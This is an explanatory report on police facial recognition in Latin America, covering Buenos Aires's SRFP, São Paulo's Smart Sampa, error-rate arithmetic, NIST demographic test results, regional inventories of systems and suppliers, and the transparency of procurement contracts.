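# Facial recognition by police in Latin American cities: what the record shows

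## How police cameras match faces to lists of wanted people

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera in real time with a list of stored faces, usually called a watchlist. Police use it mostly to look for people with open arrest warrants. Since 2019, many Latin American cities have connected their street cameras to this software. Buenos Aires, São Paulo and Mexico City are the main examples here.

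Police also run retrospective searches, in which an officer searches a face database for a match to a stored photograph or recording, such as a still from a shop robbery. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from developers around the world, describes the traditional police search in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, whatever their similarity scores, and an investigator works through them. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, all eight are wrong. That may be tolerable when a detective has a week to investigate one photograph, but it would be useless on a street, where almost nobody who walks past is on any list. Live systems therefore return a face only when its score reaches a cut-off.

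### The three systems

The Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos (SRFP) is the Buenos Aires city system for finding fugitives. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) recalls that the head of the city government, Horacio Rodríguez Larreta, gave an assurance when he presented it in 2019 that it would look only for fugitives. Its watchlist is CONARC, Argentina's national register of people wanted by the courts. The city police's video monitoring centre ran the system until a court suspended it in April 2022, and it was still suspended in February 2024. Perfil's *La vigilancia de Javier Milei y Jorge Macri* (September 2026) described the national and city governments expanding their cameras, drones and facial recognition, but this does not necessarily mean that the SRFP is running again.

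Sources disagree on how many cameras the Buenos Aires system uses. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* gives 300, while *Argentinian Court found Facial recognition unconstitutional* gives 9,500 and says all of them have facial recognition. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, the city installed the software on selected cameras from its existing network. This suggests that 300 is the number of cameras with face matching and 9,500 is most likely the size of the whole network.

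São Paulo's municipal guard operates Smart Sampa, the city's camera network with facial recognition. According to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, the city began using it to search for missing people on 9 February 2024 and for wanted people on 21 November 2024. The watchlist is the BNMP, Brazil's national database of arrest warrants, which state courts fill in and the city does not control. In the first six months of the search for wanted people, which ended in May 2025, guards stopped 1,246 people.

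C5, Mexico City's command centre, runs the city's public video surveillance and emergency telephone lines. It is not a recognition system, so it has no launch date to compare with the other two. On 1 June 2026, just before the football World Cup, C5 (2026) counted 119,653 cameras at 48,387 points, including number-plate readers. Its bulletin does not mention face matching or a watchlist, so the figure shows only the size of the camera network.

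### From the camera to the judge

Suppose a man walks past a Smart Sampa camera. The software finds his face in the video and turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network then converts it into a string of numbers called a template. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at NIST, describes this sequence in a talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). Photographs should give similar templates if they show the same person and dissimilar ones if they don't. The software compares the man's template with stored templates of the watchlist photographs and produces a similarity score for each pair, though some products search an index instead of checking every entry.

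The software reports that two faces may belong to the same person when their similarity score is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people on the list. Smart Sampa began at 90%, and the city reports raising the threshold to 92% in early February 2025. However, the guard's operating procedure, approved on 20 May 2025, still sets the threshold for operators to act at 90% for wanted people and 80% for missing people.

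A similarity score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. NIST warns that these scores are not probabilities and that each developer picks its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 300 to 10,000. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several products. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores counted as strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was too low to count as a match on that algorithm's scale. Interpreting a score of 92% therefore requires knowing how often that product, at that setting, mistakes one stranger for another.

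If the man's score reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert, which is a report of a possible match that no person has checked yet. At Smart Sampa, an operator from the municipal guard then checks whether the warrant is active in the BNMP, whether the two faces look alike, and what the video shows. A patrol car goes out only after these checks. The operator's review is useful but not independent, because the operator sees only pairs that the software has already scored as alike. According to Grother, software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained or short of time. People may be better at ruling out a match by spotting a small feature that appears in only one picture. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, the city's security ministry described the SRFP as fully automated, according to Future of Privacy Forum.

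Guards stop the man and compare him with the photograph. If he has an original identity document that shows he is someone else, or a court paper that cancels the warrant, they may let him go on the spot. If they confirm the match, or cannot establish who he is, for example because he has no papers, they take him to a police station. There the police check his identity in official systems, by fingerprint if necessary, and may look up the court file.

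A court issued the warrant, and if the police arrest the man, Brazilian law requires a hearing before a judge within 24 hours.

### Four ways it goes wrong

A false match occurs when the system links a person on camera to a stored photograph of someone else. The Prefeitura de São Paulo says this can happen with identical twins, siblings, and reference photographs too poor for an operator to judge. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches, but the system then misses more fugitives.

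A registry error is a mistake in the watchlist record itself, such as the wrong identity number or photograph. Even when the software matches faces correctly, such an error can lead police to an innocent person whose face is on file. The SRFP's design exposed it to this problem because it took names from CONARC and faces from RENAPER, the national registry of persons, so a wrong identity number in CONARC could bring up a stranger's face. São Paulo's report describes records containing photographs of two different people, and warrants with swapped names.

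A stale warrant is one that has lapsed or that a court has cancelled, but that the database still lists as active. A match to a stale warrant identifies the right person, but he may have served his sentence, been acquitted or paid what he owed. Better recognition software does not solve this problem and, if anything, makes it worse, because it will find him more reliably.

Unlike the other problems, misuse by people with access involves no technical failure. Someone with a login searches for a person they have no legal authority to look for. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that a Buenos Aires court found that the SRFP contained searches for people who were never on the CONARC list. Such a search need not lead to a street stop, so the target may never learn of it. The only trace is a log of who searched for whom, if nobody has deleted it.

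These distinctions matter when an official says that a system makes no mistakes, because the official may be counting only false matches. Holding the wrong person for two hours is a wrongful detention whichever of the first two errors caused it. It is also wrongful to detain the right person on a warrant that is no longer in force.

### Why rare errors matter

Although few of the faces scanned produce false matches, these may account for many of the alerts that send out patrol cars. The following invented numbers show why.

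In a hypothetical city, cameras scan one million faces a day, 50 of them belonging to wanted people, and the software finds 45 of the 50. If it also makes one false match per 100,000 faces, it produces 10 false alerts a day, so 10 of 55 alerts, or 18%, are for the wrong person. If it makes one false match per 10,000 faces, it is still right about 99.99% of the people who are not on the list, but it produces 100 false alerts a day, so 100 of 145 alerts, or 69%, are for the wrong person. An operator who trusted every alert would then send guards after the wrong person more than twice as often as after the right one.

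The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras. At one false match per 100,000 faces, the better software produces 10 false alerts when it scans a million faces. If only 10 wanted people are in that crowd and the software finds 9 of them, 53% of its alerts are false. These figures count alerts before an operator checks them, and a careful operator will discard many of the false ones.

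The length of the watchlist matters too, because each extra name is another chance to be mistaken for somebody. If *f* is the chance that the software confuses two particular strangers, and the list holds *N* people, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off a false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small.

Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that has a one-in-a-million chance of confusing any two people. One visitor in 2,000 would trigger a false alarm, or five a day if 10,000 people come in, which is manageable. CONARC held about 40,000 people, according to Biometric Update, and with a list of that length the same software would flag about one innocent passer-by in 25. To flag only one in 100,000, it would have to confuse two strangers only once in four billion comparisons. With some algorithms, however,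 the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the list grows. A city would have to test its software to find out whether it works this way, because the threshold doesn't show it.

### Who gets mistaken for someone else

The risk differs a great deal between groups, though the arithmetic so far uses the same risk for every passer-by. NIST reported in 2019 that the accuracy of most algorithms varies with sex, age and racial background, and its newer results show the same pattern.

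For its leaderboard updated in December 2025, NIST searched 858,098 visa-style portraits against a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. It sorted people into eight groups by sex and by whether they were born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. Each algorithm ran at a single threshold, set so that two in every 1,000 searches of East European women not in the gallery produced a false match. At that threshold, some algorithms produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

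Part of those gaps arises because the gallery held far more East Asian women than West African women, which gave East Asian women more chances of a false match. NIST therefore also estimates the rate per comparison. By that measure, one algorithm falsely matched West African women about 60 times as often as East European women, and another did so about four times as often. NIST generally finds more false matches for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young, with exceptions. Some developers have narrowed the gaps since 2019. The size of the gaps therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and a city that does not know which one it uses cannot know which of these figures applies.

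None of the eight groups is Latin American, and NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so the test does not measure skin colour directly. The closest evidence is a chart from Grother for one algorithm, which the company Innovatrics supplied in 2023. At a single worldwide threshold, the algorithm mistook one man aged 20 to 35 for another about once in 2,600 comparisons when both were born in Mexico, and about once in 24,000 when both were born in Poland. For Nigerian women over 65, the rate was one in 72. These rates are for one product in one-to-one comparisons and cannot be applied to Buenos Aires or São Paulo, but they show that a threshold that looks safe in a European trial can produce several times as many false matches in Mexico.

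The makeup of the list also affects who is falsely matched, since most false matches occur between people of the same sex and background. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a list with 80,000 men and 20,000 women, and software that confuses two women 100 times as often as two men. A woman walking past would be 25 times as likely as a man to set off a false match, even though the list has fewer women.

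False matches occur even with excellent portraits, but missed matches depend much more on how the photo is taken. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height photographs tall or short people at an angle. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists both among the causes of missed matches.

### Street cameras are not passport booths

The portraits in those tests come from a dedicated camera with an attendant, and the sitter faces forward in good light without glasses. A street camera points down from a pole at people who are moving and often turned away, and its video is compressed. NIST tests such video separately. Its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists outdoor light from one side, cameras that point steeply down and several people in one scene among its conditions.

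Face recognition software has improved greatly on video. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The share of listed people the software missed fell from 35% to 5% in an airport-style concourse, from 24% to 3% in a sports arena and from 26% to 1% in a public space.

The 1% figure comes from a test in which the threshold allowed ten false matches in 600 minutes of video, or about one an hour, with a list of 4,800 people. If 300 street cameras each produced false matches at that rate, operators would face about 300 every hour, and the city would have to raise the threshold and miss more fugitives. The figure is also for the best algorithm in the test, which may not be the one a city has bought.

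Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows that very small faces, 32 by 24 pixels in his example, can produce high scores between different people, and that false matches rise as heads turn away from the camera. Whether poor images also widen the gaps between groups depends on the algorithm, and NIST says that researchers have yet to measure this fully. It advises buyers to test the installed system with enough searches to produce a countable number of false matches, and to set the threshold for whichever group has the worst results.

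## Regional inventories: how many systems there are and who supplies them

Civil-society groups, not governments, have done most of the counting of facial recognition systems in Latin America. AlSur, a consortium of eleven organisations from eight countries, published the two widest surveys, in 2021 and 2025. In Brazil, the monitoring project O Panóptico keeps a separate national count. Its numbers are many times larger than AlSur's, so readers need to know how each group counts to interpret either set of figures.

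### AlSur's 2021 survey

*Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, by Venturini and Garay, reported the 2021 results. In April and May of that year, AlSur's member organisations filled in a standard form for each system they could find in nine countries. They sent freedom-of-information requests, interviewed companies and officials, searched news sites and procurement portals, and asked local journalists and activists. The form recorded each system's use, status and suppliers. It also recorded whether the system had a legal basis, an outside audit or an impact assessment, which is a written study of the risks to privacy and other rights, made before the system is used.

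AlSur counted only systems that a state body had set up, so it left out cameras in shops, shopping centres and private banks. It included systems that check a person's identity before they receive a public service, although these aren't used to search for people on the street.

The groups found 38 systems, and only seven of them dated from before 2018. Venturini and Garay warn that the list is incomplete.

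| Country | Systems found in 2021 | Foreign companies on record |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 10 | Enel (Italian group), in one municipality |
| Brazil | 6 | Admobilize and Johnson Controls (US), Ineo Infracom (French), Facewatch (British) |
| Colombia | 5 | IDEMIA (French), Herta (Spanish) |
| Argentina | 4 | IDEMIA (French), DATYS (Cuban), NEC (Japanese), NtechLab (Russian, reportedly) |
| Costa Rica | 3 | IDEMIA (French), Veridos (German) |
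| Mexico | 3 | Chinese, South Korean and US companies |
| Panama | 3 | Huawei (Chinese), General Dynamics Mission Systems (Canadian) |
| Paraguay | 3 | None, only Paraguayan contractors |
| Peru | 1 | None, only a Peruvian contractor |

Of the 38 systems, 22 were active, eight were in preparation, three were pilots and five were inactive. Courts had stopped two of the inactive systems, both in the São Paulo metro. Two others never started, and Chile withdrew the fifth, a phone app for issuing a digital identity password, after failures and security problems.

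Policing was by far the most common purpose. AlSur put 30 systems under public security and 31 under surveillance of public spaces, with most systems in both groups. Seven were for transport, three for migration and three for social assistance. Ten systems controlled access to social or economic rights, such as state benefits. In Brazil, for example, pensioners must prove each year that they are alive, and they can do so by sending a selfie through an app. Software then compares the selfie with the photograph on file.

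AlSur found a legal basis for 14 of the 38 systems, and most of the laws dealt with something else, such as ordinary video cameras. Three systems had some kind of audit on record, but none measured how often a working system picked out the wrong person. In Bogotá, the mayor had announced that outside audits of the city's data agency might follow. A Colombian university had reviewed the biometric equipment for a bus network's cameras, which never went into service. For the SRFP in Buenos Aires, the city's law provided for a committee of legislators.

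### What changed by 2025

In *Reconocimiento facial*, published in the Argentine newspaper Clarín, Brodersen (2025) interviewed Xavier Ibarreche, Camila Di Lorenzo and Carolina Martínez Elebi, who carried out the second survey. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the three rechecked the 38 known systems, looked for new ones in news reports, official documents and company data, and interviewed specialists in commercial practices. They added 45 systems, bringing the total to 83 in 15 countries.

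The 2025 survey covered six more countries, and its total of 83 includes systems that had already stopped, among them the SRFP, so the increase doesn't mean that the number of systems doubled. AlSur does describe sustained growth, especially in public security and migration control. Transport also remains an area of use. Global Voices' *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape* (2026) describes a pilot that Chile's transport ministry announced in 2025, in which passengers would pay with their faces.

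Country totals can hide changes in individual systems, as in Argentina. Ibarreche counted six active systems there, up from four in 2021, even though a court had suspended the SRFP in between. The active systems he named were SIBIOS, the federal government's biometric identification system, and those of the municipality of Tigre and the province of Salta. New projects were advancing in the provinces of Santa Fe and Mendoza and in Quilmes, a municipality near the capital. If those three projects make up the rest of the six, some of Argentina's "active" systems may not have been fully working yet.

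According to Ibarreche, Chile has the most active systems in the region, followed by Brazil. Brazil's ranking is more doubtful than Chile's. Chile also had the most systems in 2021. That year, AlSur could identify suppliers for only one of Chile's ten systems because public bodies were slow to answer information requests.

### Brazil has hundreds, not dozens

AlSur listed six Brazilian systems in 2021. Two years earlier, a Brazilian research institute had found the technology in 37 cities, according to Informe Manaus' *Tecnologias de reconhecimento facial são usadas em 37 cidades no país*. The first projects were mainly in transport, where intercity bus companies required a face check for service. Brasil de Fato (2020) also found transport ahead of policing. Public security, which O Panóptico tracks, has since become the main field of expansion.

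O Panóptico, a project of the Brazilian research centre CESeC (Centre for Security and Citizenship Studies), maintains a database of facial recognition projects, the money spent on them and the number of people they could watch in each state. Its published totals have risen quickly. In December 2023 it listed at least 165 projects that could watch 47.6 million people, according to Agência Brasil's *Over 47 mi may be under facial recognition surveillance in Brazil* (2023). By April 2025 there were at least 376 active projects that could watch almost 83 million people, about 40% of the population, according to O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). The latest count is 442 projects and 87 million people, which CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, gave in *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to Brazil's Chamber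 of Deputies on 30 September 2025.

The 87 million figure is the number of people in places where the technology is in use, who could walk past a camera, not the number of faces that software has scanned. Between April and September 2025, the number of projects rose by about 18%, but the number of people rose by only about 5%. That is roughly 60,000 extra people for each extra project, compared with an average of about 220,000 for existing projects. The newer projects are probably in smaller towns or in places the count already covered.

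Some of the jump from 165 to 376 may also come from better searching, since it spans the period when researchers began asking officials directly. CESeC and Brazil's federal Public Defender's Office (DPU) surveyed state governments between July and December 2024. CESeC/DPU's *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), which presents that survey, gives 337 active projects and 81 million people, most likely from an earlier cut-off date than the April figure.

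Amazonas, Maranhão, Paraíba and Sergipe didn't answer this survey, so the estimate of at least R$160 million in public spending covers only the other 22 states and the Federal District. AlSur had found projects in two of the four missing states in 2021, one at a camera centre in Itacoatiara, Amazonas, and one at a festival in Campina Grande, Paraíba.

### Foreign makers, local sellers

Venturini and Garay found that the local companies throughout AlSur's 2021 files generally don't write the software. They act as integrators, winning public contracts and assembling cameras and programs that others often make. In Buenos Aires the integrator was Danaide, an Argentine company with a contract worth about US$1.5 million. Its product, UltraIP, reportedly runs on software by the Russian company NtechLab. In Colombia, a consortium called Tecnocom led the police's biometric system and subcontracted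 parts of it to IDEMIA and Herta. In Brazil, Staff of Security imported the British program Facewatch for the Campina Grande festival.

The market for spyware and interception tools is structured similarly. SocialTIC's *Inteligencias intrusivas* (2026) describes a structural dependence on a few supplier countries, in which local companies act almost only as distributors, and argues that this limits transparency. A city that deals only with an integrator may not know whose facial recognition algorithm it is using.

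Access Now's *Surveillance Tech in Latin America* names Israel, China, Japan, Britain, France and the United States as the main origins of the region's biometric surveillance technology. Its list of companies includes AnyVision, an Israeli maker of face recognition software, alongside Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua, NEC and IDEMIA. AlSur's 2021 files record no Israeli supplier for any of the 38 systems, though one may well be present in the region.

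Di Lorenzo told Brodersen that Argentina's facial recognition technology comes from Cuba, Japan, France and Canada. The 2021 survey supports the first three. DATYS, a Cuban company founded in 2005, supplied SIBIOS with a tool that compares fingerprints and, as a secondary method, faces. The French company Morpho, now IDEMIA, worked on the same system, and the Argentine branch of Japan's NEC equipped Tigre. Canada is less certain, because AlSur listed no Canadian supplier in Argentina in 2021 and the one Canadian company in its files worked in Panama.

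The list of four countries also omits Russia and the United States, which other documents point to. The Russian products are NtechLab's and LUNA, a program that Argentina's federal police use, according to Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta*. El Ancasti's *Amnistía Internacional expuso el uso de IA y reconocimiento facial para vigilancia*, which draws on Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), reports that the Argentine state bought Clearview AI, an American service that searches faces against photographs collected from the internet. A suspended system might explain why NtechLab is missing from the list, but it would not explain the omission of LUNA.

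### When a foreign state pays

The supplier's government sometimes pays for the system. In Panama, Huawei provided the biometric technology for a security and emergency operations centre known as C2, active since 2018. China paid for the US$9.3 million contract with a loan that Panama doesn't have to repay.

Ecuador's ECU-911, a national network that connects street cameras to emergency telephone lines, is the better-known case of Chinese supply. According to Access Now (2021), it emerged in 2019 that the government had used the network to spy on political opponents and on citizens it wanted to coerce. AlSur's 2021 survey of nine countries did not include Ecuador, so it has no contract or price for ECU-911 to compare with Panama's.

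ECU-911 is strong evidence of how a government can misuse a camera network, but weaker evidence about facial recognition. An operator who knows where an opponent lives can point an ordinary camera at the front door, so a ban on face matching alone would not have prevented this misuse.

### Does the supplier's nationality matter?

Chinese and Russian companies are among the suppliers, but in the documented cases a system's country of origin does not explain very well what police do with it. Police have used systems from the same country for different purposes and systems from different countries for similar ones.

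IDEMIA's technology is in Argentina's police identification system and in the system that issues identity cards to Costa Rican teenagers. Facewatch began in Britain to help shops spot unwanted customers, and it supplied software for a public festival in Brazil. The two Russian programs in Argentina had different official purposes. The city of Buenos Aires introduced the SRFP to find fugitives, while Camacho Gutiérrez describes the federal police using LUNA to identify people at protests in 2022 and March 2025, under different governments.

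Russian software identified protesters in Argentina. El Ancasti reports that the Argentine authorities also used the American system Clearview AI to cross-check data on protesters and activists. Ecuador's government used a Chinese network against its opponents. In these cases, the buyer's aims and the absence of anyone to stop them explain the use better than the maker's country does.

This is only a rough test. Researchers wrote about these cases because something had gone wrong, so lawful uses that drew no attention are missing, and most of Chile's suppliers are unknown. A fair comparison would need search logs from systems made in different countries but used under similar laws.

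Nationality seems to matter more for who makes the sale and on what terms. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, attributes purchases to skilful outreach by companies, many of them foreign, and to fear of crime in large cities and politicians' faith in technical solutions. Access Now adds that companies sometimes give their products away to open a market or win political favour. Buyers also seek out the technology. In January 2019, according to Brasil de Fato, a group of deputies and senators elected for the party of Brazil's new president, Jair Bolsonaro, travelled to China mainly to learn about its surveillance system.

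Funding could also affect which suppliers the research focuses on. AlSur carried out the 2021 survey with money from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that the US Congress finances. Venturini and Garay dwell on the Chinese companies Dahua and Hikvision, but they also criticise IDEMIA and Facewatch.

### What the inventories miss

The inventories most obviously miss secret systems. According to press reports cited by Camacho Gutiérrez, Argentina's federal police bought LUNA in July 2024 after trying it out since 2018. If so, the police already had the program when AlSur surveyed Argentina in 2021, but it is not among the four systems in that survey. The authorities have refused to answer information requests about LUNA's technical specifications and purchase. Paraguay has treated details of its systems as a matter of national security, and the Paraguayan digital rights group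 TEDIC has gone to court over the refusals to disclose them. TEDIC's *Not with my face* describes a deployment without transparency or oversight.

Relying on announcements causes the opposite error, because an inventory can include a system that never worked. Bogotá's plan for face matching on its TransMilenio bus network began with a 2015 agreement worth about US$3.1 million. City officials had received warnings that the system needed a database of photographs, which did not exist. AlSur recorded it as "deactivated" in 2021, although it had never been activated. Chile's plan to catch fare dodgers with facial recognition ended the same way. Even a contract and installed cameras don't prove that a system works. In Paraguay, the local press has questioned whether the police's face matching works.

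Police statements before protests are harder still to classify. In Lima, the police announced facial recognition linked to street cameras and drones for the marches of 27 and 28 September 2025. In Colombia, the police announced in November 2019 that a helicopter with high-definition cameras would identify disruptive protesters. Camacho Gutiérrez calls the Colombian case a "supposed" use. Such announcements are poor evidence that a system exists, though they may frighten people away from a march whether or not the software runs. Inventories may also miss short deployments, such as the facial recognition cameras that Global Voices describes at a Shakira concert in 2026.

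Private systems can also matter to the police. Privacy International, a British campaign group cited by Venturini and Garay, reported that at least three Brazilian shopping centres were using Facewatch in 2019. The governor of Rio de Janeiro had announced that he wanted to let police exchange lists of suspects with facial recognition companies. An inventory limited to state systems would miss the private cameras involved in such an exchange.

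The number of systems recorded in a country also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. CESeC has followed the subject in Brazil for years, and even it cannot track everything the systems do. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports that CESeC identified 509 arrests between 2019 and 2022, while Nunes said the true number was much higher. A country without a comparable research group could have a short list because it has few systems or because nobody has searched properly. Either could explain why Peru had only one listed system in 2021.

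The inventories count each project once, regardless of its size or type. Smart Sampa, which serves Brazil's largest city, counts the same as a scheme in a small town, and Argentina's SIBIOS, which relies mainly on fingerprints, counts the same as the SRFP, which scanned people in the street. The totals show where the technology has spread, but they cannot be used to rank countries by how closely police watch residents.

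## Contracts and tenders: what the public could learn before the cameras were switched on

Contracts and tender papers are usually the earliest official record of what a government wants from a facial recognition system. A buyer can use them to set a maximum error rate, require tests and secure the right to inspect the product later. Four purchases show how much the public could learn in advance: the SRFP in Buenos Aires, Smart Sampa in São Paulo, stadium cameras in Paraguay and the Argentine government's licence for Clearview AI.

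### Buenos Aires had a launch date before it had a supplier

In early April 2019 Diego Santilli, deputy head of the Buenos Aires city government, announced that the city would start using its cameras to look for fugitives. He already had a launch date of 23 April, according to El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes*. The city published the tender papers on 3 April and awarded the contract on 22 April, and the facial recognition system (SRFP) started on 24 April. These dates come from *#ConMiCaraNo* (2019), for which the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC), an Argentine civil rights group, searched the official gazette and the city's procurement site.

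ADC's dates, which are based on the procurement records, put 19 days between the city publishing the tender and Danaide, the integrator, winning the contract. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Twisted Eye in the Sky Over Buenos Aires* (2023) repeats media reports that the gap was six minutes. Human Rights Watch's letter to the mayor, *Facial recognition system and children's rights* (2020), dates the tender papers 4 March, probably because of a misreading of "3/4", which means 3 April in Argentina.

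ODIA, the Argentine digital rights group that later sued the city of Buenos Aires, counted 22 days from the tender papers to the launch. It called that pace unusual and even illogical for such a critical system, according to a Buenos Aires administrative court's ruling in *ODIA y otros contra GCBA* (2022).

Danaide received the contract, worth US$1,511,300, without an open competition, possibly because the new service had to work "natively" with the video platform that the police already used in their monitoring centre and in the Anillo Digital, a ring of number-plate readers. Danaide had said in 2018 that it had installed some 8,000 cameras on public roads. *Anillo Digital* (2025), a report by the city's auditors, AGCBA, found that the plate readers ran on Danaide's product, Ultra IP. If that was already so in 2019, few other companies could have met the requirement in three weeks. Keeping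 one platform is a reasonable aim, but compatibility does not show whether the platform's face matching works well.

ADC lists few technical requirements. The service had to compare faces in live police video with a photographic database that the ministry would supply, hold up to 100,000 faces, send alerts and store them in encrypted form. The list contains no maximum rate of false matches and no minimum share of fugitives to find. The capacity was more than twice the length of CONARC, which should have been questioned. Longer lists generally bring more false matches, so the requirements should have included a limit on errors as well as on the number of faces.

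A resident searching the procurement site for facial recognition could easily have missed the purchase. Amnesty International found that the technical papers describe a "comprehensive video analysis service", while the site's summary describes installing video cameras for road surveillance. The city extended the contract in 2020 and 2021. It had switched the SRFP off in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 lockdown, and the 2022 court order kept it off.

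### What the city disclosed after the launch

ADC sent the city a list of questions the day after Santilli's announcement. The security ministry asked for more time and replied on 21 May, almost four weeks after the SRFP had started. The official who signed the reply wrote only that the price and terms of the contract were outside their responsibilities. ADC found both the award and the price on the city's own procurement site. Three days after its reply, the ministry sent a copy of the award papers.

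In response to a second request, the ministry had by July named the software and explained that it ran on 300 cameras at a time, rotating among all those in operation. The ministry also described the tests before the launch, in which police and ministry employees with different features walked past cameras, some in glasses, hats or hoods, while testers varied the camera, the angle and the light.

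Varying the conditions was sensible, but a staff trial mainly shows how often the software recognises people who are on the list. It measures false matches poorly, because mistakes between strangers are too rare to count in a small group. Berlin's police ran a larger trial at a railway station in 2017 and 2018, comparing live video with a watchlist. Human Rights Watch reports an average false alarm rate of 0.34%, or three to four in every 1,000 people who passed. Buenos Aires had no comparable figure to publish.

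The ministry said the SRFP was right more than 90% of the time. It did not disclose the similarity threshold, and ADC could not check the percentage from the data it received. The ministry did report that the system identified 595 people between 24 April and 4 June 2019. Five of the alerts were for people who were not in CONARC, and 263 were for people whose warrants were no longer in force but whom the courts had not removed from the register. If the two groups do not overlap, 327 of the 595, or 55%, were people the courts still wanted.

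The ministry could therefore be right about its software and still send police after the wrong people almost half the time. It blamed most errors on CONARC, especially on wrongly entered identity numbers.

The percentages are also hard to compare because officials did not say what they were percentages of. According to Human Rights Watch, the city government publicly cited error rates of 3% or more. The underground carried about 1.4 million passengers a day. If only a tenth of them had passed a live camera, a 3% error rate among them would have produced 4,200 false alerts a day. ODIA cited ministry figures in court of 3,059 alerts in total by 15 August, or about 27 a day. The 3% must therefore be a share of alerts or of some other small group, not of passers-by.

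By 30 October, the police had handed 1,648 people over to the courts. ODIA divided that number by those 3,059 alerts and arrived at a third figure, concluding that the system was 54% effective. However, the two counts are from different dates, and some of the other alerts may have correctly identified fugitives whom the police failed to reach. This dispute would not have arisen if the contract had defined the error rate.

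### Finding out who wrote the face-matching software

The ministry told ADC that Danaide had developed UltraIP but did not mention NtechLab, the reported maker of the face-matching component. Human Rights Watch pieced together the connection from press reports and NtechLab's website, which listed Ultra IP as a partner in May 2020. When a judge later investigated the SRFP, the city refused to tell him who had supplied the algorithm, and a Danaide employee would not discuss it even under oath, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

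Outsiders can use the name to look up test results. Human Rights Watch used NIST's results for three algorithms submitted by NtechLab to calculate that they falsely matched children aged 10 to 16 six times as often as adults aged 24 to 40. It also found at least 166 children in archived versions of CONARC from May 2017 to May 2020, although the city had told ODIA that the register contained no minors. The city told ADC that it had tested the SRFP only on adults, and it had not asked Danaide to check for bias against children.

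The calculation is more a warning about the SRFP than a measurement of it, because NIST used posed photographs and the version of NtechLab's software in Ultra IP may differ from those the company submitted. Still, a procurement officer who knew the maker's name could have asked the same question before signing.

### São Paulo debated the plan before buying

São Paulo's residents had far more warning. On 3 November 2022, fifteen months before Smart Sampa began searching for missing people, a city council committee held its second public hearing on the plan. According to the transcript (Câmara Municipal de São Paulo, 2022), Eduardo Suplicy, who chaired the hearing, described a plan for at least 20,000 cameras with facial recognition in the city centre to detect wanted people, number plates, lost objects and "suspicious" behaviour. The municipal guard would share the images with the traffic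 authority, the ambulance service and civil defence.

That was a much wider job than the SRFP's. The Buenos Aires rules limited searches to people in CONARC and to "tasks" that prosecutors and courts requested, a term that ADC already considered too open-ended. The search for suspicious behaviour has no watchlist, so no judge has named the person beforehand, and someone has to decide which behaviour counts as suspicious and train the software to detect it. Suplicy feared that racial stereotypes would shape that decision. Critics also objected to the first draft's wording on skin colour.

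The councillors proposed safeguards that the city could have written into the tender. Daniel Annenberg, who had requested the hearing, wanted signs near the cameras, an e-mail address where people could ask for their data to be deleted, and regular deletion of images. Celso Giannazi wanted the city government to bring the project to the council for debate. The municipal court of accounts also reviewed the tender, and a lawsuit temporarily halted it.

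Annenberg pointed out a weakness in the legal case for such safeguards. A state appeal court had recently let the São Paulo metro continue its own facial recognition contract. The judges reasoned that Brazil's data protection law allows the cameras when their only purpose is public security. Where the general law does not cover policing, the contract is one of the few places to set limits on errors, storage and access.

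The hearing did not stop Smart Sampa. São Paulo later published the system's similarity threshold and the date when the city raised it, though it would be too much to credit the hearing for that. Buenos Aires did not publish this information when ADC asked.

### Paraguay signed the contract before it had a law

In October 2023 Paraguay's National Secretariat of Sports signed an agreement worth US$1,733,000 with the company ITTI for facial recognition cameras at football stadiums. Congress did not pass Law 7269/2024, which authorises such cameras, until the following year. Two journalists, Leonardo Gómez and Josué Congo, uncovered the agreement through information requests, according to TEDIC's *Con mi Cara No* (2026).

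The debate on the law was weaker because legislators were deciding whether to allow a technology that the state had already agreed to buy. The state could not have written the law's conditions into the agreement because the law did not yet exist. Paraguay also had no general data protection law at the time. It adopted one in November 2025 and does not expect to apply it until late 2027.

An earlier TEDIC article describes the stadium cameras as already installed, but by mid-2026 the group reported that they were not yet in place. Officials renewed their plans after trouble at a match between the country's two biggest clubs on 19 April 2026. Almost three years after the signing, the government could therefore still set conditions before switching any cameras on.

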